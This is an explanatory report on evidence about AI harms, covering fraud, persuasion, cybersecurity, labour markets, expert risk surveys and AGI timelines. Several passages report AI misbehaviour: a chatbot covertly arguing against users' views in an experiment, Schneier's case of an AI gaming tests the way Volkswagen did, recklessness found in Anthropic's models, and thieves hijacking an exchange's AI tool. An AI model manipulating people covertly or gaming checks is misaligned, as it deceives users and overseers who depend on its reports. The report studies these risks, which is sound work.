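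Fraud records often don't show whether criminals used AI. Victims who complain to the FBI know what the caller asked for, but often can't tell whether software cloned the voice. Banks, which supply the figures of the British industry body UK Finance, can see how the money left an account, but usually not whether a model wrote the messages that persuaded the customer to send it. A total for AI-enabled fraud based on complaints therefore counts only the cases in which somebody recognised or suspected AI, and misses the most convincing fakes. Total fraud losses don't depend on anyone recognising AI, but they don't show what share it caused.

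Whether a crime counts as abuse of AI can depend on the definition, as one theft shows. In late October hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Futurism reported in November that, according to Binance's investigation, the thieves had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element, because none of the other steps needed AI. He argued that the victim's use of AI had created an opening.

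By Segal's account, the theft was more an attack on an AI system than an attack by one. An estimate of the cost of AI-enabled crime in 2026 could reasonably include the whole $6.3 billion or leave it out, and that choice might affect the total more than thousands of smaller cases. To decide how much of the loss AI caused, we would need to know whether the thieves could have got in another way. They prepared for months, which suggests they were determined enough to look for one.

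### Persuasion

Abuse can also target opinions. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from AISI and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is more worrying for fraud because people gave money rather than just reporting a change of mind, and a scammer also has to talk strangers into paying.

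In politics, the usual fear is that a company or government might bias a popular chatbot to influence millions of users without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something like this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

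The two experiments are compatible. AI can be very persuasive when someone sits down to discuss a question with it, but has much less effect when the question comes up in passing. Secrecy may not be the main reason for the difference, because the open conversation was also the one devoted to the topic. People in an experiment have also agreed to take part, while a campaign would have to get voters to start the conversation and stay in it.

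A covert campaign could make up for some of its weaker effect on each person by reaching more people. By these figures, a covert campaign that reached everyone would move average opinion about as much as an open one that reached one person in 21. A one-point shift in opinion could matter in a close referendum if it carried over into votes. But only someone who controls a widely used chatbot could run the covert campaign, while anyone with a capable model, including the other side, could attempt the open one. The experiments suggest that secretly manipulating a whole electorate is harder than many people feared. They are less reassuring about persuasion that targets one person at a time and asks for something specific, which is how most scams work.

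### Damage without a rogue AI

Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, thinks that focusing on computer crime is too narrow. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, Schneier (2026) defines a hack as something that a system's rules permit but its designers neither foresaw nor wanted. By that definition, tax codes and financial regulations can be hacked just as software can, and accountants have done it for centuries. He expects AI to find many such loopholes without any major breakthrough and without the AI being malicious.

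Schneier describes two ways this could happen. Someone could give a model the world's tax laws and ask for profitable loopholes, which would be abuse, or at least close to it. Or a model could exploit a loophole by accident while pursuing an ordinary goal, which would be failure. Schneier considers the accidental kind worse because people might never find out. Volkswagen's engineers programmed its cars to behave differently during emissions tests, and it took years for anyone to catch them. An AI system told to maximise performance and pass the test could find the same trick, and its makers would be pleased with the result without knowing how the system achieved it.

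The recklessness that Anthropic found in its own models makes the accidental version plausible. Schneier's extension of his argument from software to society is less certain, because software gives an attacker instant feedback and social systems often don't. A model can try thousands of variations of an exploit overnight and see which ones work. A tax scheme works only if the authorities accept it, and a court may take years to decide. Legislators can also change the rule once they notice. Loopholes that take effect immediately, such as those in automated trading or online welfare claims, are therefore more likely to cause harm early than those that have to survive a lawsuit. If Schneier is right about the rest, the harm would barely appear in crime statistics, since much of it would be legal.

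### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Most of these dangers have a counterpart on the defensive side. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak argues that AI will end up helping defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. He starts from the reasons software is insecure today:

- Companies earn more from new features than from fixing flaws, and other people often bear the cost of a break-in. If writing code becomes almost free, companies no longer have to choose between the two.
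- Hospitals, city halls and other small institutions can't afford staff to install every update and watch the network all night. AI agents could do both.
- People fall for tricks. AI systems do too, but for different ones, so a combination of the two could be harder to fool than either alone.

In the longer term, AI might also make it practical to prove mathematically that widely used programs have no flaws of certain kinds, which would leave attackers none of those flaws to exploit.

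Barak is less sure about biological weapons. Such attacks have been very rare, but he isn't sure whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. He thinks a model's refusal to answer dangerous questions mainly helps gain time for better detection of outbreaks, faster vaccines and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. This uncertainty is an important limit on his optimism, because a pandemic is much more likely to cause mass death than a stolen database is.

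Even in cybersecurity, Barak allows that attackers may adopt AI earlier than defenders. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, thinks this is already happening. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes a post in which he argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One reason is that an attacker whose agent makes a mistake loses one attempt, while a mistake by a defender's agent could shut down a hospital's network. The NCSC does not consider autonomous defence mature enough to rely on.

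A simple calculation shows why the timing matters. Suppose administrators install a fix on half of the remaining vulnerable computers every *H* days, and attackers need *D* days after its release to build a reliable attack. The share of computers still exposed when the attack is ready is:

share exposed = 0.5^(*D* ÷ *H*)

| Days to build an attack (*D*) | Days to fix half the computers (*H*) | Share still exposed |
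|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 25% |
| 10 | 30 | 79% |
| 10 | 5 | 25% |

These numbers are invented, but under the same calculation, if AI makes attackers six times faster, defenders must also become six times faster to keep exposure the same. In the PHP case, Trail of Bits had a working attack within about four days of the fixes. With a 30-day *H*, 91% of computers would still have been exposed at that point. The calculation leaves out the considerable benefit of finding flaws before criminals do. But each fix protects only the people who install it, and the number of fixes is growing. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the developers of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month.

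Barak may therefore be right about the long run, but that would not protect anyone in 2027. His argument does suggest how to shorten the transition. He wants companies and governments to put at least as much effort into speeding up defenders as into blocking attackers, and particularly to help small institutions with routine maintenance. Anthropic followed the same logic when it gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations first, but the hospitals and city halls on Barak's list need someone to install the resulting fixes more than they need a better way to find flaws.

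How long the transition will last is uncertain. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI's progress had changed the risk calculation for every organisation. A month earlier, in *Cyber chief* (2026), it had predicted AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. By late 2028 it will be clear whether this harm came when officials expected it. The damage from such an attack would depend heavily on how quickly engineers could restore power and water, by hand if the computers stayed down.

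## Labour-market data on economic disruption

Economic harm from AI can be harder for its victims to detect than a break-in, which a company usually discovers eventually. If AI leads a firm not to advertise a job, the graduate it would have hired will probably never know. Economists therefore look for disruption in statistics about large groups of workers, and their main difficulty is working out how much of any change AI caused.

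### Estimating employment without AI

Nobody can observe how many people would have jobs in a world without AI, so researchers use a comparison group instead. A job is *exposed* if AI could do or speed up many of its tasks. The usual method, *difference-in-differences*, is a subtraction:

estimated effect = change in employment in exposed jobs − change in employment in less exposed jobs

If employment falls by 5% in exposed jobs and rises by 3% in the others, the estimated effect of AI is a loss of 8 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if employment in the two groups would have changed in the same way without AI, which is doubtful. Accountants and roofers, for example, differ in many ways besides their exposure to chatbots. The US Federal Reserve also began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies were cutting back after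 hiring too many people during the pandemic.

Employers can react to AI before they use it. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) describes an IT services firm that paused hiring while it considered using AI instead. It also reports that the Federal Reserve's business contacts mostly saw little effect on employment so far. Because employers can react before adopting AI, the workforce data company Revelio Labs measures exposure and actual adoption separately in its *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026).

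Most studies use one of three kinds of data:

- Payroll records cover millions of workers and are only weeks old, but they include only the payroll company's clients and rarely show which employers use AI.
- National surveys represent the whole workforce, but they reach too few young people in each occupation to give precise results.
- Adoption surveys linked to official registers show who uses AI. The firms that adopt it may have been growing faster or slower than others anyway.

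### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), from Stanford, is the best-known payroll study. It uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could plausibly take over.

There was no widespread job loss in the sample. Employment rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the group most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

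The 19% is the gap in employment between two groups of occupations, not the share of young people who lost work. Someone who becomes an apprentice electrician instead of a junior programmer lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other, so the gap counts that person twice. Total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%, although it grew in every older age group, by as much as 11%.

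The 19% is also not directly comparable with the headline figures from earlier versions. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported a 16% decline after adjusting for shocks to individual firms. By the simpler measure they now prefer, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it widened by four points in eleven months.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Departures fell at least as much in exposed jobs as elsewhere. The losses were largest in occupations where people mainly use Anthropic's Claude to automate tasks, with no similar pattern where they mainly use it to assist their own work. Base pay hardly changed, though the records leave out bonuses and shares. Young women lost more ground than young men, probably because more of them work in exposed occupations.

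Brynjolfsson and colleagues then tested other possible causes by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, again among workers aged 22 to 25.

| Rival cause taken into account | Remaining gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 or 17 points, depending on the measure |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9 points |
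| Interest rates, remote work and graduates together | 8 points |

The check on interest rates may miss what higher rates did to software companies and consultancies, because it relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, and those changes mostly affected manufacturing and construction.

Over-hiring during the pandemic is a less convincing explanation. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020 and had lost that gain by November 2022. If firms were only correcting their over-hiring, the fall should have stopped there, but it continued for about another 17 points. Excluding computer occupations barely changes the result, and excluding technology firms shrinks it only slightly.

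Education is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because exposed jobs tend to be graduate jobs. If something else has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the comparison will overstate AI's effect. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at university, adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range. The lower estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from a loss of about 19 points to a gain of about 1.

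Poor schooling for recent graduates can't fully explain the gap between more and less exposed occupations, because the gap also appears where few or no workers have degrees. The Stanford team found a similar one in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025), whose figures now run to the first half of 2026, found that the number of American workers under 30 fell by about 9% over three years in the most exposed quarter of occupations and rose by 3% in the least exposed. Among those without a bachelor's degree, the fall in the most exposed quarter was about 15%.

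### What national statistics add

ADP's clients are larger than the average employer, and their staff work in more exposed occupations. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their data with a national census survey for 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll records but only 2 points in the survey, which was indistinguishable from zero. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps were similar, at 23 and 21 points. The results differed in education, health and public administration, where the survey showed exposed jobs for young people growing much faster than others. The payroll result is therefore credible for private-sector offices, but the 19% can't be generalized to the whole economy. Some of the missing entry-level workers may have found jobs at small firms outside ADP's sample.

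The Yale Budget Lab found that the mix of occupations across the American workforce stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, as Brookings reported. This agrees with the Stanford totals. It is weak evidence about beginners, who are too small a group to shift the national mix much; workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample.

Fairlie and Wu (2026) present a more direct challenge in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. They used the government's monthly household survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 with previous summers. They found no spike in unemployment, and no significant rise relative to older graduates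 or to young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking didn't change the result.

The two results can both be right, partly because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a shop still counts as employed. In *Graduating Into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) measured each college major's exposure from the jobs its graduates used to get, then followed employment and earnings after graduation. They report that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% for the most exposed majors, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. The unemployment rate would miss most of that lost income. It also averages exposed majors with the rest, so the noise in a monthly survey could hide a 5-point fall in a few of them.

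Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment was related to how easily people can do a job from home. This supports another explanation that competes with AI, that managers don't want to train beginners they rarely meet. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work explained much of the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson's team followed their method as closely as it could with payroll records and still found an effect of AI exposure, so the results seem to differ because the data do.

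Slower hiring also appears in unemployment data. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because people took longer to find new jobs, not because they lost old ones faster. California may be an exception. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, use unemployment insurance claims to track job loss there, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from the same team that exposed graduates are losing jobs at higher rates.

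AI explains only part of the slowdown in hiring, however. The rate at which Americans leave unemployment fell between July 2023 and March 2026, and *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) breaks down that fall by group of workers. The rate fell most for workers with steady careers in exposed occupations, but they are a small share of the unemployed and account for at most about a third of the total fall. Workers in less exposed occupations account for roughly half. The paper uses an exposure score from 2020, before chatbots, so it may put some occupations in the wrong group. Even so, blaming AI for the whole weak job market leaves unexplained why people in less exposed occupations are also struggling to find jobs.

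### Firms that adopted AI

If AI is the reason young people can't find office jobs, the firms that use it most should have cut their hiring most. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, present Danish data that can be used to test this. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants and customer support staff. They linked the answers to official records of earnings, hours and job changes up to December 2024.

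They could rule out average effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours, even for people who used chatbots every day. Employment of young people in exposed occupations was also falling in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots hired as many beginners as those that didn't. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported a similar pattern in France in *Generative AI* (October 2026). Permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, yet total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

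Work inside the Danish firms did change. Most chatbot users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some took on new ones, such as checking what the AI had written. Chatbot users were also more likely to change occupation. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who did than for other employed workers, but too few people switched to affect the average.

The Danish and American researchers agree that young people's employment in exposed jobs has fallen, but disagree about the evidence that AI caused it. The Danish records stop before AI agents became common, which limits what they show about 2026. But the gap in the American payroll data had reached 13 points by 2024, so the difference in dates doesn't fully explain their disagreement.

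Part of the answer may be that the Danish comparison group was using AI too. About 40% of workers at workplaces with no chatbot policy, tools or training had used a chatbot at work anyway. Comparing two groups that both include users understates the effect of chatbots on each. Firms that stop recruiting while they decide whether to buy AI would also blur the comparison, because they look like non-adopters with weak hiring. Alternatively, something other than AI may be affecting exposed jobs everywhere.

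Brynjolfsson and colleagues have one piece of evidence on the other side, which is that young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19% in the American states where people use Claude most, and fell least where they use it least. States with heavy use differ in other ways, though, including how many technology companies they have, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of similar firms in the same country. Attributing the whole gap to AI would overstate the present evidence, mainly because of the Danish result.

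### Call centres and students' choice of major

Call centres should be among the first workplaces to shrink, because chatbots already answer customers' questions. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount had fallen year on year in each of the latest eight quarters, but in none of the previous 62, which go back to 2009.

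The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that outsourcing in the Philippines is still growing. The industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and had revenues of $40 billion. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, quotes an economist who thinks AI is fuelling the industry's expansion.

Both trends can occur together if companies close call centres in rich countries and move the remaining work to cheaper ones. The Philippine total also includes IT and other office services, so call centres could be shrinking inside a growing industry. The national total would then hide a problem for beginners, and The Straits Times does report that the difficulty is in entry-level openings. According to Revelio Labs, call centres in poorer countries were a dependable route into formal office jobs for more than a decade,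 but that route is now narrowing.

Students may be responding to job losses they expect. A Goldman Sachs analyst quoted in Fortune (2026) says that students have usually taken a few years to react to a weaker job market, but may be moving faster now because AI gets so much attention. *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI*, from the American think tank EIG, found no general movement away from degrees exposed to AI. It suggests that AI's effect on jobs may still be too unclear to guide students, and that courses may change instead of students switching degrees.

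A move away from majors exposed to AI would make later employment data harder to interpret, though it wouldn't itself be a loss of jobs and might spare some people a disappointing job search. Students who started university in 2026 will mostly graduate around 2030. If fewer of them train as programmers, fewer young programmers will be working that year, regardless of how many employers want to hire.

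### Capability has grown much faster than job losses

In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is judged at least as good as the professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

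No labour statistics could yet show the effect of that model, which came out on 9 November. The Stanford payroll data end in June. Even in newer data, a sixteenfold rise in the score need not mean that employment falls sixteen times as fast.

Suppose a client can try an AI agent first and hire a freelancer if the result is poor. This saves money on average when:

chance of success × freelancer's fee > cost of running the AI and checking its work

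An AI attempt at a $500 project is worth spending at most $12.50 on if the chance of success is 2.5%, and about $206 if it is 41.3%. Many clients who had no reason to try AI in 2025 would therefore have one now, so the effect on freelancers could be quite sudden. But clients who tried AI first would still need a person for nearly 59% of projects, and lower prices might lead them to order more work.

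The index is a weaker guide to jobs than to freelance work. A freelance client has already decided what to buy, and Narayanan thinks making that kind of decision is part of what keeps engineers employed. Firms also take time to reorganise. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) distinguishes two effects of AI adoption that can work against each other. A more productive firm may want more workers of every kind, while AI takes over tasks that particular workers used to do.

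The index is therefore most informative for freelancers, who felt the effects of AI early. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online platform where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Other research it cites found that demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%.

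### Predictions of job loss and their record

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the most specific prominent forecast. In May 2025 he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That window ends in May 2030, so the forecast can't have failed yet, but we can compare its pace with the data.

If the losses came evenly over five years, about 11% of those jobs would have gone by June 2026. The number of young people in exposed jobs at ADP's clients fell by 11%, but over more than three and a half years, most of them before he spoke. The gap between exposed and less exposed jobs widened by four percentage points in the eleven months to June 2026. At that rate it would reach about 36% by May 2030. Job losses are therefore behind his forecast even in the data most favourable to it, though a faster decline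 later could still make him right. His unemployment figure looks much further off. In *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, Berger (2026) saw growing evidence in September that the American labour market's recovery was regaining momentum.

Other forecasts have done worse:

- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that customer support jobs would be "totally gone", as Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, recalls. Call-centre employment is down by about a twentieth. Fairlie and Wu note that Altman has since said he expected more displacement by now than has occurred.
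- Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, worried that the graduates of 2026 might face their highest unemployment in years. Fairlie and Wu found no such spike that summer.
- Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". That is hard to reconcile with the hiring of beginners, unless the whole gap has another cause.

The investor Marc Andreessen objected that until December 2025 AI wasn't good enough to do the jobs firms were cutting. The payroll gap had already reached 15% by July 2025, so if he is right, most of it must reflect employers' expectations or something unrelated to AI. That would fit the Danish finding that firms that adopted AI cut no more jobs than other firms. His claim would also mean that the direct effects of capable AI have barely begun to appear in the data.

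Disruption across the whole workforce has lagged behind what the heads of AI companies predicted and roughly fits the view that AI spreads slowly. Experienced workers in exposed jobs have so far lost little, and some have gained. Beginners in those jobs have fared much worse, and freelance writers were affected within months. Entry-level office jobs have declined as Amodei described, but more slowly, and some unknown part of the decline would have happened without AI.

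## Expert surveys and forecasts

The heads of AI companies have mostly predicted faster job losses than the data show, and they have products to sell. Larger groups of specialists and experienced forecasters have also made numerical predictions about what AI will do, and some are now old enough to check. These older predictions can show whether AI's harms came sooner than expected. Current ones give some idea of whether specialists think extreme risks can still be reduced, though opinion is weak evidence about events that have never happened.

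### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland polled 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. They used the *Delphi method*, in which members of a panel see each other's answers and arguments without knowing whose they are. This lets people change their minds without deferring to whoever is most senior. The survey had three rounds:

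1. In September 2025 the experts gave their ratings and, if they wished, their reasons.
2. In October the researchers showed them how the whole panel had answered, along with the anonymous reasons, and the experts could revise their ratings.
3. In November the researchers repeated this with the October results.

About four in five experts completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks within their expertise, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for the five years to September 2030. "Substantial" harm, the middle level, meant 1 to 99 deaths or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Catastrophic" harm, the top level, meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or something the researchers considered comparable, such as global democratic collapse.

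The top level therefore includes some conventional harms. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some AI risks already cause more damage than that each year. A familiar harm could therefore count as "catastrophic" if it grew large enough. The choice of threshold greatly affects the estimates. In an earlier forecasting tournament, which defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, the estimated probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. The MIT and Queensland panel gave far higher estimates, although its members were also different people.

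The experts rated each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies take no new measures against AI's risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The table gives the panel's average probability of a catastrophic outcome for five of the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
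| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment (AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones) | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems) | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm at 12%, and inequality and unemployment at 11%. None fell below 5%.

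These averages hide a lot of disagreement. Median ratings of expected harm were mostly around "substantial", but experts differed sharply over how likely a catastrophe was. If a fifth of a panel answered 80% and everyone else answered 7%, the average would be about 22%, a figure nobody gave. Comments on misalignment were similarly split, with some experts finding a catastrophe plausible because models could already deceive people, and others denying that AI has goals of its own.

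The experts may also have been more worried than their colleagues, since some had nominated themselves and each rated the dangers they worked on. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that many of its authors were also on the panel. The researchers acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events over short periods.

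### Whether experts think extreme risks are more avoidable

Mitigations lowered the risks closest to the extreme end by the most percentage points, with drops of about 10 for dangerous capabilities, 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, and 8 for misalignment. The reductions for environmental harm and for inequality and unemployment were not among the largest. This could mean that experts think extreme risks are avoidable but structural harms, which arise from how markets and institutions work, are hard to reduce. Some of their comments support that reading. One expert called inequality "deeply entrenched", and another pointed out that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

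But measures that worked equally well against every risk would still lower the higher estimates by more points. If they removed 40% of each risk, a 20% risk would fall by 8 points and a 10% risk by 4. The researchers acknowledge this effect and say their design can't separate it from a real difference in how avoidable the risks are.

Comparing proportional falls removes some of this distortion and weakens the contrast. Power centralization, a structural problem, fell by 39%, only a little less than dangerous capabilities. Competitive dynamics, also a structural problem, fell by more than any other risk in the table. Different people also rated different risks. Only 34 experts reported expertise in environmental harm, compared with 120 for dangerous capabilities, so two figures of 12% may come from groups with different outlooks.

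Nobody asked the experts which measures would work or how hard each risk would be to reduce. The description of "pragmatic mitigations" was deliberately brief, so one expert could have imagined voluntary testing while another imagined strict licensing. The results suggest that most of these experts think useful action is still possible, because they expected the mitigations to reduce every risk. But the panel put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment at 9% even with mitigations, so these experts don't regard the problem as easily solved.

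Whether anyone takes such measures depends partly on who suffers if they don't. Experts judged the public and the users of AI to be the most vulnerable to almost every risk, but assigned most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose models. A developer that slows down to make its models safer bears all the losses from the delay, while everyone shares the benefit. But not all the experts wanted to put the burden on developers. One compared AI to a knife and argued that if knife makers were held responsible for every stabbing, they would end up selling blunt knives.

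### Why the 24 figures cannot be added up

Under business as usual, the 24 probabilities add up to more than 200%, so the total is not itself a probability. The total is this high partly because the categories overlap. For example, if two countries raced to build more capable models, one country released a model too early, and criminals used it to shut down hospitals across a continent, that single disaster could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks.

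The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how closely the risks are connected, which the survey didn't ask. If 18 separate risks each had a 10% chance and were independent of one another, the chance that at least one would happen is:

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

If the risks instead tended to happen together, the chance could be as low as the largest single figure, about 22%. The same answers are consistent with both numbers, so the study doesn't show that catastrophe is likely by 2030. The 22% also isn't the chance of extinction, since a financial loss alone could count as catastrophic.

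### When powerful AI will arrive

The time left to prevent an extreme harm depends on when AI becomes capable of causing it, and forecasts of that date now differ by more than twenty years. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported in November that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as the following year. The same month, Nextgov/FCW reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

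The most detailed of the early forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development substantially. A company with this technology would do better with AI researchers and no people than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

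A much later forecast comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict and regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters. The survey asked about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), defined as AI on sale to customers that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

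| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | superhuman AI | about 2028 |
| Experts polled by the institute | April–May 2026 | AGI, as defined above | 2050, if before 2100 |
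| Superforecasters polled by the institute | April–May 2026 | AGI, as defined above | 2047, if before 2100 |

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so the median date without that assumption would be slightly later. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive this century and, if it did, a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and the same method gives 40% by 2050.

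Differing definitions explain some of the gap between these dates. In the same survey, the median expert expected AI to complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80% success, by 2030, twenty years before the panel's date for AGI. A system could therefore do a full day's software work, and perhaps most AI research, without meeting a definition of AGI that requires it to do every office occupation at a competitive price.

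But definitions can't explain the whole gap. The AI Futures Project also forecasts AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks, which requires more skill than outperforming 90% of professionals. It gives this a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the institute's experts gave the lower skill standard about a 20% chance by 2039. The institute's requirements about price and public sale, and its condition that most of the panel agree AGI exists, could cause some delay, but probably not decades. The two groups seem to disagree mainly about what happens after AI starts to speed up its own development.

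The two groups also answered at different times. The AI Futures Project's main new evidence was METR's estimate, described earlier, that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. METR published it in November, six months after the institute's panel answered. Even so, three months earlier, the most optimistic member of the AI Futures Project had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The new evidence moved that group's forecast by a year or two. A similar shift would still leave the institute's panel expecting AGI in the late 2040s.

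The remaining difference is who made the forecasts. The AI Futures Project's researchers work full time on rapid AI progress and became known for a scenario about it, while the institute's panel also includes economists, policy researchers and industry leaders. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by 80,000 Hours, describes a similar trade-off between groups of forecasters. Company leaders see the next generation of models before anyone else, but did not define AGI clearly. Superforecasters have a proven record of predicting current events, but that skill may not carry over to something new that is decades away.

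### How much weight the 2027 forecast can bear

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project extended recent trends in a straight line or a simple curve, which gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. They also used their existing computer model of AI progress, keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. The median date for a superhuman researcher in those futures was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 times in May.

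Most of these methods rely on figures from or about Anthropic, so they aren't independent. METR would not have been surprised if the true pace was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If it was near the lower end of that range, keeping only the model's futures with a speed-up of 1.7 would have selected the wrong ones.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved both later and earlier. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. That was the group's single most likely year, but its median dates were somewhat later. By February 2026, Kokotajlo expected AI to automate all coding in 2029, and Lifland expected it in the early 2030s. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's date to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported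 that little had changed and that the three felt somewhat more confident. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they would infer from METR's report in November.

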